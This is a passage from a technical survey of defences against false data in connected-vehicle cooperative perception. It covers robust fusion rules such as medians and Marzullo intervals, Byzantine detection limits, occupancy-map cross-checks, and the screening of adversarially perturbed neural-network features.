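Ansari and colleagues identified 16 attacks and rated two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. The ratings combine how easy an attack is to repeat, how much harm it can do and how hard it is to detect. They considered the attacks easy to detect if receivers applied the proposed defences, which mostly need redundant information from honest neighbours or extra sensors. The ratings may therefore understate the risk at places that only one or two cars can see. An attack can also disrupt driving even when it is detected. In one of their examples, a car switches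 to a fail-safe mode after noticing that reports of ghost vehicles and emergency braking contradict its own sensors.

### From a report to a revocation

A receiver that detects a suspicious message can ignore it and report it to a misbehaviour authority, which is part of the credential system. According to 5GAA, the authority investigates, looks for corroboration and decides whether to revoke the sender's certificates, including any that would become available to the sender later.

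To do this, the authority must link a car's pseudonyms, which receivers cannot do. In the US design, every pseudonym certificate contains a number derived from secrets held by two separate linkage authorities, so neither can link a car's pseudonyms alone. To revoke a car, the system publishes a pair of secret values that let any receiver calculate the numbers on the car's current and future certificates. Each week's values are computed from the previous week's with a one-way function, so the published pair does not expose the car's earlier trips.

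The authority also needs to be able to judge the reports it receives. 5GAA warns of slander attacks, in which false reports lead the authority to revoke an honest car's certificates. One attacker using many pseudonyms could look like several independent accusers. If the authority can link pseudonyms that belong to the same car, it can count accusing cars instead of pseudonyms, but this reduces the reporters' privacy.

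The delay before a revocation takes effect depends on the system. ISO/TC 204 explains that US-style systems make more use of revocation lists, while European ones rely on short certificate lifetimes. A revocation list works only once a receiver has downloaded it. If the authorities instead stop issuing new pseudonyms, the old ones remain valid until they expire, so a car with a two-week supply can keep sending valid messages for two weeks.

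Before either step, other vehicles have to detect the misbehaviour and the authority has to investigate it. Even if this took only an hour, a car sending ten messages a second could send 36,000 in that time. The receiver at the left turn has to decide within seconds, so revoking B's certificates can protect only the drivers who encounter B later.

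## Combining measurements of a single quantity

Once the receiver knows which reporters could see the approaching car, it must combine their measurements into one distance. Suppose the car is 43.5 metres from the junction. Four honest reporters put it at 43, 44, 45 and 43 metres, and a liar reports 62. The mean of the five numbers is 47.4 metres, almost four metres too far. Raising one report by D metres raises the mean of n reports by D/n, and nothing limits D. If the liar reports 1,043 metres, the mean is 243.6 metres.

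A liar can also send different numbers to different receivers. Ao, Wang and colleagues point out in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* that two receivers' means then differ by the gap between the two lies divided by n, so the difference between the means has no limit either.

### Medians and trimmed means

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of the reports that someone must replace with arbitrary values to move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of n reports it is 1/n, because one report is enough. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) notes that the definition is not useful for bounded quantities. A car's heading can be wrong by at most 180 degrees, so no rule for headings breaks down in this sense, even if a liar can reverse the result.

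The median is the middle value of the sorted reports. In the example it is 44 metres, whether the liar reports 62 or 1,043. Its breakdown point is about one half, so it tolerates f liars among 2f + 1 reporters, the same limit as a majority vote. With an honest majority, at least one honest report is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it, so the median stays within the range of the honest reports.

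The liar can still move the median between 43 and 44 metres by reporting a very short or a very long distance. When only just over half of the reporters are honest, the liars can push the median to either end of the range of honest reports. For example, if three honest reporters give 43, 44 and, by mistake, 52 metres, and two liars report 1,000 metres, the median is 52 metres.

The trimmed mean, used earlier to show the effect of a wrong f, discards the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. With f = 1, it discards 43 and 62 and averages the other three values to get 44 metres. If a false value survives, at least one honest value lies on each side of it, so this result also stays within the honest range. In the example, the liar can move the result only between 43.3 and 44 metres, because averaging reduces its influence. The breakdown point of the trimmed mean is (f + 1)/n.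 With exactly 2f + 1 reports, trimming leaves only the median. Robots without a central receiver can repeat the trimming over many rounds to approach a common estimate.

Neither rule removes an error that the honest reporters share, such as a half-metre offset in a map they all use.

### The geometric median for positions

To combine reported positions on the road, the receiver could take the median of the east–west and north–south coordinates separately, but the result would depend on the direction of the axes. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points, does not depend on the axes. *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) uses it to merge independent estimates.

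The geometric median is the point where the reports would balance if each pulled on it with the same force, however far away it was. A false report 1,000 metres away pulls no harder than one 10 metres away, so the breakdown point is again one half.

Suppose a share α of the reports is honest, with α above one half, and every honest report lies within r metres of the true position. *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) proves that the geometric median is at most r/(2α − 1) metres from the true position. The balance of pulls also gives a tighter limit. If the result is D metres away, with D greater than r, each honest report pulls it towards the true position with a force of at least $\sqrt{1-(r/D)^2}$. The liars can pull the other way with at most one unit each. The pulls can balance only if

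$$\alpha\sqrt{1-\frac{r^2}{D^2}} \le 1-\alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad D \le \frac{\alpha\, r}{\sqrt{2\alpha-1}}.$$

If r is 1 metre, this limit is 1.03 metres with four honest reports out of five and 1.34 metres with three. The liars can therefore push the result slightly outside the area that contains the honest reports, which they can't do to the median of single numbers.

Other rules accept a lower breakdown point in return for greater accuracy. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes one that repeatedly adjusts the weight of each data point. In simulations, it was almost as accurate as averaging only the clean data, but it seemed to break down when about 28% of the data was false.

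### Marzullo's intervals

A single number doesn't tell the receiver how precise the measurement is. In the method of Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, each report is an interval that should contain the true value. The result runs from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The receiver can find it as follows:

1. Sort all the lower and upper ends into one list. Where a lower and an upper end are equal, put the lower end first.
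2. Go through the list from the smallest value, adding one to a count at each lower end and subtracting one after each upper end.
3. Take the first value at which the count reaches n − f as the lower end of the result.
4. Go through the list from the largest value in the same way to find the upper end.

Suppose the honest reporters in the example send [41, 45], [42, 46], [43, 47] and [42, 44], and the liar sends [60, 64]. The midpoints are the five numbers used above. With f = 1, a point must lie in at least four of the five intervals to qualify. Moving up from 41, the number of intervals containing the current point rises to three at 42 and four at 43. Moving down from 64, it first reaches four at 44. The result is [43, 44], which is narrower than any of the reports.

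The true distance lies in every honest interval, so at least n − f intervals contain it, and so does the result. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, checked this argument with PVS, a proof checker. The argument holds for any f below n. If only two reporters can see the car, and they send [41, 45] and [60, 64], the result with f = 1 is [41, 64]. The receiver can't tell which report is wrong, but the car must be at least 41 metres away.

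Marzullo explains that applying a safety rule written for exact values to an interval requires choosing whether the rule must hold for every value in the interval or for at least one. If the receiver turns only when every distance in the interval leaves enough time, up to f liars can make it wait but can't make it turn too early by exaggerating the distance.

### How wide the result can be

By Marzullo's Theorem 1, the result is no wider than the (2f + 1)-th narrowest report when n ≥ 2f + 1. At least n − f reports contain the lower end of the result, and at least n − f contain the upper end. Since there are only n reports, at least n − 2f contain both ends and are therefore at least as wide as the result. In the example, the third-narrowest report is 4 metres wide, and the result is 1 metre wide.

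This limit is less useful if liars can send intervals of any width, because the report that sets it may be false. Suppose two honest reporters send [40, 44] and [43, 47], and a liar sends [0, 200]. With f = 1, a point needs to lie in only two of the three intervals, and the liar's interval covers both honest ones. The result is [40, 47], which is 7 metres wide, although each honest report is only 4 metres wide. A fourth reporter who honestly sends [42, 46] reduces the result to [42, 46].

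Theorem 2 therefore requires n ≥ 3f + 1, or four reporters to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two. At least f + 1 of the reported intervals then contain the whole result, and at least one of these is honest, so the result is no wider than some honest interval. With only 2f + 1 reporters, the receiver can get a similar guarantee by setting a maximum width and discarding any wider report.

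Marzullo's paper states a stronger version of Theorem 2, which Rushby and Ao et al. repeat, limiting the result's width to that of the (f + 1)-th narrowest honest interval. This stronger version is not true in general. If the honest reports are [40, 45], [45, 50] and [40, 50], and a liar sends [0, 200], the result is [40, 50]. This is 10 metres wide, but the second-narrowest honest interval is 5 metres wide.

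Honest reporters must also state their uncertainty correctly, because any interval that misses the true value counts towards f. Suppose each honest interval contains the true value 95% of the time and the errors are independent. All four honest reporters in the example are then right only 81% of the time. In the other 19%, the liar and at least one honest reporter are wrong, which exceeds f = 1, so the guarantee is lost. Intervals that are right 99.9% of the time would reduce this to 0.4%, but they would be about two-thirds wider if the errors follow a normal distribution. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) compares averages over subsets of the sensors, so it needs neither stated widths nor known limits on the noise. It still needs at least 2f + 1 sensors.

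### Lies close to the truth

Any report that doesn't overlap the result must be false, so the receiver can discard it and reduce both n and f by one. This identifies the liar that sent [60, 64]. If the liar sends [44.5, 48.5] instead, the points from 44.5 to 45 also lie in four intervals, and the result widens to [43, 45]. The false report now overlaps the result, so the receiver can't identify the liar. The result also includes the gap between 44 and 44.5, which only three intervals cover, so the true distance can't be there.

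A small change in one report can also make the result jump. When the liar reports [45.1, 49.1], the result is [43, 44]. If the liar shifts its report by 10 centimetres, to [45, 49], the upper end of the result jumps by a metre. Rushby warns that in a control system such a jump could reach the actuators as a "thump". Two receivers that get slightly different versions of the same report could also compute noticeably different results.

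Schmid and Schossmaier (2001), in *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition*, removed the jump with a simpler rule. The lower end of the result is the (f + 1)-th largest lower end among the reports, and the upper end is the (f + 1)-th smallest upper end. Only false reports can have a lower end above the true value, and there are at most f of them, so the (f + 1)-th largest lower end can't exceed the true value. The same argument works for the upper end. If every reported end moves by less than δ, the ends of the result also move by less than δ, which is the Lipschitz condition in the title.

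Schmid and Schossmaier prove that no other rule that meets this condition and always contains the true value gives a narrower interval. Their rule needs 2f + 1 reporters if the false intervals miss the true value, and 3f + 1 if they contain it but are far too wide. The result then lies inside at least one honest interval. Smoothness can widen the result, however. With the liar at [60, 64], the rule gives [43, 45] instead of [43, 44]. Discarding the liar's report first would restore [43, 44], but it would also restore the jump at 45 metres.

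The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm produces a single number as well as an interval. It divides the line into regions by how many reports cover them and keeps those that at least n − f reports cover. It then averages the midpoints of these regions, weighting each by its number of reports. If the liar reports [44.5, 48.5], the regions are [43, 44] and [44.5, 45], each with four reports, and the estimate is about 44.1 metres.

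| Rule (f = 1, true distance 43.5 m) | Liar at [60, 64] | Liar at [44.5, 48.5] |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of midpoints | 47.4 | 44.3 |
| Median of midpoints | 44 | 44 |
| Trimmed mean of midpoints | 44 | 44 |
| Marzullo | [43, 44] | [43, 45] |
| Schmid–Schossmaier | [43, 45] | [43, 45] |
| Brooks–Iyengar (number) | 43.5 | 44.1 |

Ao and colleagues analysed how far a liar can drive two receivers apart by sending them different intervals. Let s be the distance between the first and last points that at least n − 2f honest intervals cover. If all the honest intervals overlap and f is below n/3, two Brooks–Iyengar estimates differ by at most

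$$\frac{s}{1+\dfrac{n-f}{(2n-f)f}}.$$

In the example, s is 3 metres, so the limit is about 2.1 metres. Under Marzullo's method, the lower end of one receiver's result and the upper end of the other's can be the full 3 metres apart. But the Brooks–Iyengar estimate can also jump, because a region's width doesn't affect its weight. If the liar's interval overlaps the honest ones by only a centimetre near 45 metres, that overlap counts as much as the metre-wide region from 43 to 44, and the estimate rises from 43.5 to about 44.2.

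With many sensors, the result can be narrower if most faulty readings are close to the truth. Prasad, Iyengar and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Characterization of Fault Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks*, call such faults tame, as when vibration shifts a dial's needle. Their method scores each region covered by at least n − f reports by how many other reports overlap those that form it, and keeps the highest-scoring region. They consider it unlikely that wildly wrong sensors would cluster in the same place. This is reasonable for broken dials, but colluding attackers would cluster deliberately, so the method does not guarantee that the result contains the true value.

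### Quantities that change over time

An interval must widen as it ages. If the report [41, 45] is 100 milliseconds old and the car is approaching at between 10 and 20 metres per second, the car has covered 1 to 2 metres and the interval becomes [39, 44]. Marzullo adds that if sensors can fail and then recover, f must cover every sensor that fails at any time while the receiver is collecting readings.

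The receiver can also use the motion itself to check the reports. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study systems of the form

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + e(t).$$

Here x is the state, which for the approaching car is its distance and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes at each step, C describes what each sensor measures, and y holds the readings. The error e is zero for an honest sensor and can take any value for an attacked one. The task, which control engineers call secure state estimation, is to recover x from several steps of readings.

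Fawzi and colleagues prove that this is possible with f attacked sensors if and only if any two different states would, over time, produce different readings on more than 2f sensors. This is the condition from the section on the fault assumption, that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2f are removed.

Suppose two sensors measure the car's distance and three measure its speed, with f = 1. One distance sensor shows 44 metres and the other 54, and both readings fall by 1.5 metres every tenth of a second. All three speed sensors show 15 metres per second, which fits both distances. Either distance sensor could be the false one, so four honest sensors out of five are not enough to determine the distance. Removing the two distance sensors leaves only speed readings, which don't determine the distance. If a third sensor measured distance, at least one distance sensor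 would remain after removing any two sensors, and two successive readings from it would also give the speed.

The receiver in this example can still tell that something is wrong, because detecting an attack on up to f sensors only requires that the state stay recoverable after any f are removed (*Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers*, 2025). Some of the sensors could also be protected, and *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes an algorithm for choosing which. Here, protecting one distance sensor would be enough, because the receiver would know which reading to believe.

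Fawzi and colleagues show that observing for more time steps can increase the number of attacks a receiver can correct only until the number of steps reaches the number of state variables, which is two for distance and speed. They also prove that almost all choices of A and C reach the maximum, just under half the sensors. This result doesn't cover matrices in which certain entries are exactly zero, such as a speed sensor's response to distance, so a designer has to check the actual set of sensors.

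The receiver can find the state by searching for the smallest set of sensors whose removal leaves readings that all fit a single trajectory. With ten sensors and f = 3, there are 120 sets of three to try, and with 30 sensors and f = 10, there are about 30 million sets of ten. Fawzi and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. They propose a faster method that totals each sensor's mismatch over the whole period and chooses the state with the smallest sum across sensors. For a single unchanging number, this gives the median. This method can fail where the exact search succeeds, because a few sensors that respond very strongly to some difference in state can outweigh all the others.

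Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, because taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation. Connected cars come and go within seconds, so f must include every car that lies at any time during the estimation period.

Their model also leaves out ordinary noise. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), later work extended the guarantee to noise and modelling errors, and introduced a decoder that avoids trying every set of sensors. Modelling errors matter because drivers change speed. If the approaching car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a prediction based on constant speed is wrong by 2.5 centimetres after a tenth of a second and by 2.5 metres after one second. The receiver has to allow for this much mismatch before treating a sensor as faulty, so it can miss a lie of the same size.

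## Deciding whether an object is really there

The rules for combining distances assume that the hidden lane contains something to measure. If B invents a car there, a precise estimate of its position is useless. If B hides a real car, the receiver may have nothing to measure. The receiver therefore has to decide first whether there is an object at that spot.

### Counting votes

A k-out-of-n rule accepts an object if at least k of the n eligible observers report it. To stop f liars from inventing an object on their own, k must be greater than f. To stop them from suppressing an object that every honest observer reports, k can be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1, the same bound as for a majority vote. With five observers and one liar, k can be 2, 3 or 4.

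The choice among these depends on how often honest observers are wrong. Suppose each honest observer detects a real object at the spot with probability 0.9 and reports a non-existent one with probability 0.01, and that their errors are independent. The liar always reports the opposite of the truth. If a car is there, only the four honest observers can vote for it. With k = 2, the receiver misses the car if at most one of them detects it, which has probability

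$$0.1^4 + 4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0037.$$

If the lane is empty, the liar supplies one vote for the ghost, and the receiver accepts it if at least one honest observer makes a false detection. This has probability $1 - 0.99^4$, or 0.039.

| Votes required | Misses a real object | Accepts a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.0004% |
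| 5 | 100% | Almost never |

If the fifth observer were honest too, requiring two votes would miss 0.05% of real objects and accept 0.1% of ghosts.

Requiring a majority, here three votes, is not always the best choice. Requiring only two avoids about 4.9 misses per hundred real cars but adds about 3.9 ghosts per hundred empty lanes. If a missed car is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, two votes are better whenever the lane is occupied more than about 0.8% of the time.

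These figures get worse when honest detectors fail together. If heavy spray hides the car from all of them at once in 2% of cases, the receiver with k = 2 misses 2.4% of real cars instead of 0.4%.

### Weighing the votes

With these error rates, a "yes" is stronger evidence than a "no", but a simple count gives them the same weight. An honest "yes" is 90 times as likely when a car is there as when the lane is empty (0.9 against 0.01). An honest "no" is about 10 times as likely when the lane is empty as when a car is there (0.99 against 0.1). The optimal method, the Chair–Varshney rule, therefore multiplies the odds of a car by 90 for each "yes" and divides them by about 10 for each "no". *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that when some reporters lie, using this rule requires knowing which ones they are and how often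 they invert their answers. A receiver rarely has this information.

*Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) derives the best rule for a receiver with less information, which knows either only the probability that any given reporter is lying or exactly how many are. Suppose two observers report a car, three report an empty lane, and any liar inverts its own detection. If everyone is honest, these reports multiply the odds of a car by about 8. If exactly one of the five is lying, they multiply the odds by 1.1, so the receiver learns almost nothing. If each observer independently has a one-in-five chance of lying, the factor is 0.45, and the same reports favour an empty lane.

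### The half-inverted limit

Engineers have studied this problem as distributed detection, in which many cheap sensors each send one bit to a central receiver, for example to detect a radio signal. *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data* (Vempaty, Tong and Varshney, 2013) reviews the work on sensors that falsify their data. The best-known limit from that work is that the reports become useless once half of the sensors invert their answers.

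The derivation is short. Let α be the share of reporters that invert their own detections, $P_d$ the probability that any reporter's sensor detects a real car, and $P_f$ the probability that it detects a non-existent one. The probability that the receiver gets a "yes" from a reporter is

$$(1-\alpha)P_d + \alpha(1-P_d) \quad \text{if a car is there,}$$

$$(1-\alpha)P_f + \alpha(1-P_f) \quad \text{if the lane is empty.}$$

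The difference between the two probabilities is $(1-2\alpha)(P_d-P_f)$. At α = 1/2 it is zero, and both probabilities equal one half. Since the reporters err independently, every possible list of reports is then equally likely whether or not a car is there, and the receiver can only guess from how often the lane is usually occupied. More reporters don't help as long as half of them invert their reports. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) prove in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* that one half is the smallest share that can make the reports useless to the receiver in this model.

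When α is below one half, the reports still carry information, but less as α grows. With the error rates used above, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.89 when nobody lies, 0.53 when a fifth of the reporters invert their reports and 0.18 when two-fifths do. As α approaches one half, the number of reporters needed for a given reliability grows as the inverse square of this gap.

Liars who outnumber the honest reporters do less damage if they invert every report. If 60% of reporters do this, the receiver gets a "yes" with probability 0.42 when a car is there and 0.60 when the lane is empty, and a receiver that knew this could reverse the answers. According to Kailkhura and colleagues, the liars must sometimes tell the truth to make the reports useless to the receiver, and at 60% each of them would invert five out of six readings. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed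 Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* also finds that constant inversion is not necessarily the most damaging strategy.

The one-half limit assumes that liars rely on sensors as fallible as everyone else's. Earlier work by Marano, Matta and Tong assumed that they know the truth. Kailkhura and colleagues consider this unrealistic in practice but useful as a bound. For connected cars it is quite plausible, because a hostile car parked beside the hidden lane can see whether it is empty. If such liars always report the opposite of the truth, the receiver is blind when $\alpha = (1-\alpha)(P_d - P_f)$, so

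$$\alpha = \frac{P_d - P_f}{1 + P_d - P_f}.$$

This is 47% for the sensors in the example. It falls to 33% if honest sensors detect only 60% of objects and make false detections 10% of the time, as they might at long range.

### Maps of free and occupied space

Voting requires each observer to state what it saw at the spot. With raw or feature sharing, vehicles make no such statements, and with object sharing, silence about a spot is ambiguous. The map-comparing detector that Zhang and colleagues built, which they call Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), addresses both problems. Each vehicle sends an occupancy map alongside its normal data, marking the road around it as free, occupied or unknown. CAD works as follows:

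1. **Find objects.** The vehicle discards LiDAR points off the road, fits a plane to the ground and removes the points on it. It groups the remaining points into clusters and marks the outline of each cluster as occupied.
2. **Find free space.** It divides its surroundings into 360 one-degree sectors and splits each by distance. A section is free if all the points in it lie on the ground. Everything else is unknown, including the area behind obstacles and anything more than about 50 metres away.
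3. **Send the map.** It estimates each object's motion since the last sweep and broadcasts this with the map, which takes about 10 kilobytes.
4. **Align the maps.** The receiver moves the objects in each map to where they should be at the time of its own latest sweep.
5. **Compare the maps.** The receiver looks for places that one vehicle marks as occupied and another as free. It raises an alert if such an area is large enough, and then merges the maps, marking the disputed areas as unknown. Where its own map covers a place, it keeps its own answer.
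6. **Check the detections.** The receiver compares the boxes from collaborative perception with the merged map. A box in free space suggests a ghost object, and an occupied area outside every box suggests a removed one.

If $O_i$ and $F_i$ are the occupied and free areas in vehicle *i*'s map, the disputed area in step 5 is

$$\bigcup_{i,j} \left(O_i \cap F_j\right).$$

In step 6, the receiver measures how much of each box overlaps the merged free area and how much of each occupied area lies outside all the boxes. It ignores mismatches below a set size, because small ones also arise from honest errors in timing and position.

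Suppose B sends false features that create a ghost in the hidden lane, which A's map marks as free. If B's map leaves the lane unknown, the merged map shows it as free, and the receiver detects the ghost in step 6. But if B's map marks the ghost's location as occupied, the two maps disagree, the merged map shows that spot as unknown, and step 6 finds nothing wrong. The receiver still has the alert from step 5, but can't tell whether A or B is wrong. If it waits whenever a spot is in dispute, B can still delay it. Waiting does stop B from using the same trick to send the receiver into a real car, because A's map would mark that car's location as occupied and put the spot in dispute.

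An attacker could also create disputes all over the map, leaving the receiver with only its own map to rely on. The share of all detection errors that CAD found, including honest mistakes, would then fall by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the attack. But an attacker that contradicts the receiver's own map exposes itself, because CAD trusts the receiver's sensors.

CAD can work only if at least one honest vehicle sees the spot. In simulation, the honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the receiver and 99.9% within 10 metres. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has little chance of lying undetected at a dangerous distance. But an attacker can aim for the uncovered 4.4%, and places where the receiver most needs help, like the hidden lane, are more likely to be uncovered.

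### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks and CAD on 211 traffic scenarios, including eight recorded with real cars at Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town. The simulated success rates given earlier for a single attacker against raw and feature sharing were all at least 86%. A second attacker raised these rates by only about 5 percentage points for raw sharing and 2 for feature sharing. When a tenth of messages were lost, the attacks still succeeded at least 60% of the time.

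With raw sharing, the attacks worked better when the attacker was close to the target and honest vehicles were far away. With feature sharing, distance made little difference, so a nearby honest car gives less protection. But removing objects was hard against one feature-sharing network that merges proposed boxes in a second stage, much as object sharing does.

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 3%. Their breakdown by attack gives somewhat lower detection rates:

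| Sharing and attack | Attacks detected | All detection errors found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, ghost | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Raw, removal | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Feature, ghost | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Feature, removal | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Object, ghost | 80.8% | 84.8% | 2.7% |

The middle column includes honest errors, such as a distant car the detector missed. It is low for removals mainly because many missed objects were beyond the range of the maps. Distance also explains most of the false alarms, over 80% of which concerned places more than 60 metres from any honest vehicle. Even so, a 3% rate may be too high for automatic braking. If it applied independently to every sweep, a car would have a false alarm about every three seconds.

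Small road users are harder for CAD to check because it measures a conflict by its area. Its false-positive rate was about 14% for pedestrians and about 6% for cyclists. CAD found 78% of the errors in tests with ghost pedestrians, but only 38% in tests with removed pedestrians, which matter more for safety.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CARLO, a defence that examines each point cloud separately and checks whether the laser points in a box could have come from a solid object. It detected 77.7% of the errors from their attack on raw sharing, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. When they made the false points obey the physics more closely, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Even an attacker whose own data is physically plausible can't change what an honest car detects from another angle.

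### Results from the real cars

The eight Mcity scenarios covered a right turn, an unprotected left turn, a right turn at a T-junction and a merge from a parking place, each tested once with a ghost attack and once with a removal attack. Each scenario had three connected cars: an attacker, a receiver and an honest car. Each recording lasted five seconds, for 400 frames in all.

The attacks on raw sharing created a ghost in 87% of frames and removed a real car in 79%. The attacks on feature sharing did so in 92% and 95%. In the emulation, every attack caused the needless stop or collision it was meant to cause. CAD found 85.3% of the errors with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, close to the simulated results for ghosts.

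In the right turn, the ghost was in the receiver's blind spot, but the honest car's sensors showed that the road there was empty. This exposed the ghost when it was 15 metres from the receiver. In the merge, the receiver's own LiDAR had picked up the approaching car, but the attacker's data made the shared detector miss it. CAD detected an occupied area without a box and gave a warning 2.1 seconds before the collision.

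On average, the alarms came 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 22.5 metres in that time and needs about 19 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it would have to start braking within a quarter of a second. The warning would be more useful to a car that is waiting or moving slowly, like the one at the left turn. The results come from only eight planned scenes with the same three cars, so they can't show how often a real road would have an honest witness in the right place.

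### Checking lists of objects

With object sharing, receivers can run similar checks on the lists. A connected car that appears in someone else's list also broadcasts its own position, so the receiver can compare the two positions. Ansari and colleagues warn that this isn't trivial because the messages arrive at different times, and the receiver has to predict how the car moved in between. They want the standard to specify whether all vehicles should use the same prediction method. The comparison can't expose a ghost that B describes as a car without a radio.

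In *Assessing Trustworthiness of V2X Messages*, Su, Jin and Song propose that a vehicle check each object reported to it against its own sensors. If the object should be in range but the vehicle doesn't detect it, the vehicle rejects the report and warns other vehicles. If the object is out of range, the vehicle rejects the report once it has received two or more such warnings.

This can go wrong at the left turn, because Su and colleagues model a sensor's range as a circle with a radius of 150 metres and ignore obstacles. The hidden lane is inside the receiver's circle, so the receiver would reject A's honest report of the approaching car as a ghost. The model also assumes that nobody can fake a warning. Otherwise, two liars could make the receiver discard any real object beyond its range. The simulation had three vehicles, including the attacker, so it could not test the rule with warnings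 from two different honest cars.

In *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*, Redmill and Srinivasan (2025) of Ohio State University take obstacles into account by having each car send its free space along with its boxes. The receiver first compares every pair of cars. If one car reports a box in space that the other marks as free, the receiver lowers the trust score of the car that reported the box. If both cars have reported such boxes, the receiver first sets aside those that match each other or belong to a connected car. It then checks the remaining cars against its own view, requiring any box that lies mostly in its own free space to be close to an object it has detected.

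The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a receiver turning left at a T-junction. A hidden attacker reported a ghost object behind a real car. The attacker's report first conflicted with an honest car's after about 6.3 seconds, and the receiver excluded the attacker at about 7 seconds. With a lower exclusion threshold, the attacker stayed in the group long enough for passing traffic to block the honest car's view, and the attacker's trust score briefly recovered. The method also sometimes wrongly flagged honest cars, probably because the detectors made more errors in dense traffic. Exclusion is permanent, so such a mistake could remove the only honest car reporting to the receiver.

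One honest car that can see the spot is enough to expose a ghost, a reported object that isn't there. Redmill and Srinivasan's method does not cover removed objects, which are real but left out of a car's report. They say that detecting these requires at least two honest cars with overlapping views. With only one, their rule for pairs of cars can lower the honest car's trust score. If B falsely marks the hidden lane as free and A reports the approaching car, A's box lies in B's free space, so the receiver lowers A's score instead of B's.

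In another test, the attacker sent the wrong position and heading for itself, which shifted every object it reported. The method usually missed errors below 0.4 metres and 10 degrees, so a careful attacker could usually avoid detection by staying within these limits. Some of these errors could still be harmful, since a heading error of 10 degrees shifts the reported position of an object 20 metres away by about 3.5 metres. When the position errors were slightly above 0.4 metres, only the check against the receiver's own view identified the attacker.

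Redmill and Srinivasan run these checks before combining the boxes. Each car states a variance $\sigma^2$ for each coordinate of a box, and the receiver averages the matching boxes with weights proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. This favours precise sensors, but also cars that overstate their precision, so it matters that the checks come first. If an honest car states a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and a liar claims 0.1, the liar's box gets 96% of the weight. The method treats boxes as matching if their IoU is at least 0.15, so if the checks missed the liar, it could shift the combined box for a 4.5-metre car by about 3 metres.

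After averaging, the receiver discards boxes whose position and size are too uncertain. On V2V4Real, a set of recordings from two cars in Columbus, Ohio, this method reached an average precision (AP) of 0.70. AP is the standard object detection score, from 0 to 1, and here a detection counts as right if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The usual way of merging object lists scored 0.55, and the best feature-sharing method scored 0.67. Part of the gain came from a better detector, which scored 0.48 without sharing, against 0.40 for the detector in the older results. Still, on this dataset, sharing lists that receivers can check object by object was no less accurate than sharing features.

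## Screening shared neural-network features

Much of the research on collaborative perception uses feature sharing, which gives the receiver no list of objects to check. Most defences therefore try to find false feature maps and leave them out of the merge.

### Why a vote doesn't work

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses maps of 32 × 32 cells with 256 numbers in each, or about 262,000 numbers per vehicle. No single number means "car" or "empty", because the network learned during training how to combine them.

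Taking the median of each number across the reporters, as the receiver would with distances, can erase a real object from feature maps even when nobody is lying. Honest distance reports measure the same thing and should be close together, whereas honest feature maps from different places differ. At the left turn, A's features show the approaching car, while the receiver's and C's are blank behind the truck, so the median of the three would erase the car.

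The network can also turn many small changes into a large one. Suppose its confidence that a cell contains a car is a weighted sum of the cell's 256 numbers, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Raising the numbers with positive weights by 0.1 and lowering the others by 0.1 increases the sum by 2.56. Every participant runs the same detector, so an attacker can use its own copy to work out damaging changes. Researchers simulate such attacks with standard methods such as PGD and C&W, which keep each change within a set limit.

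In tests by Hu and colleagues on V2X-Sim, one attacker using projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced average precision (AP) from 0.80 to 0.30 when allowed to change each number in its shared feature map by up to 0.25. Two attackers reduced it to 0.13. The altered maps looked almost identical to the originals when plotted.

Training the detector on attacked data helps only against familiar attacks. In *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a detector trained against the PGD attack scored 0.76 under PGD but 0.43 under another attack, C&W, which is lower than the 0.64 the receiver scored when it ignored everyone else's data.

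### Searching for a clean group

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, proposed an early screening method called ROBOSAC, which uses the receiver's own view as its reference:

1. The receiver runs the detector on its own features alone.
2. It picks s reporters at random, merges their maps with its own and runs the detector again.
3. If the two results are similar enough, it uses the joint one. Otherwise it draws another group.
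4. If it runs out of draws, it uses its own result.

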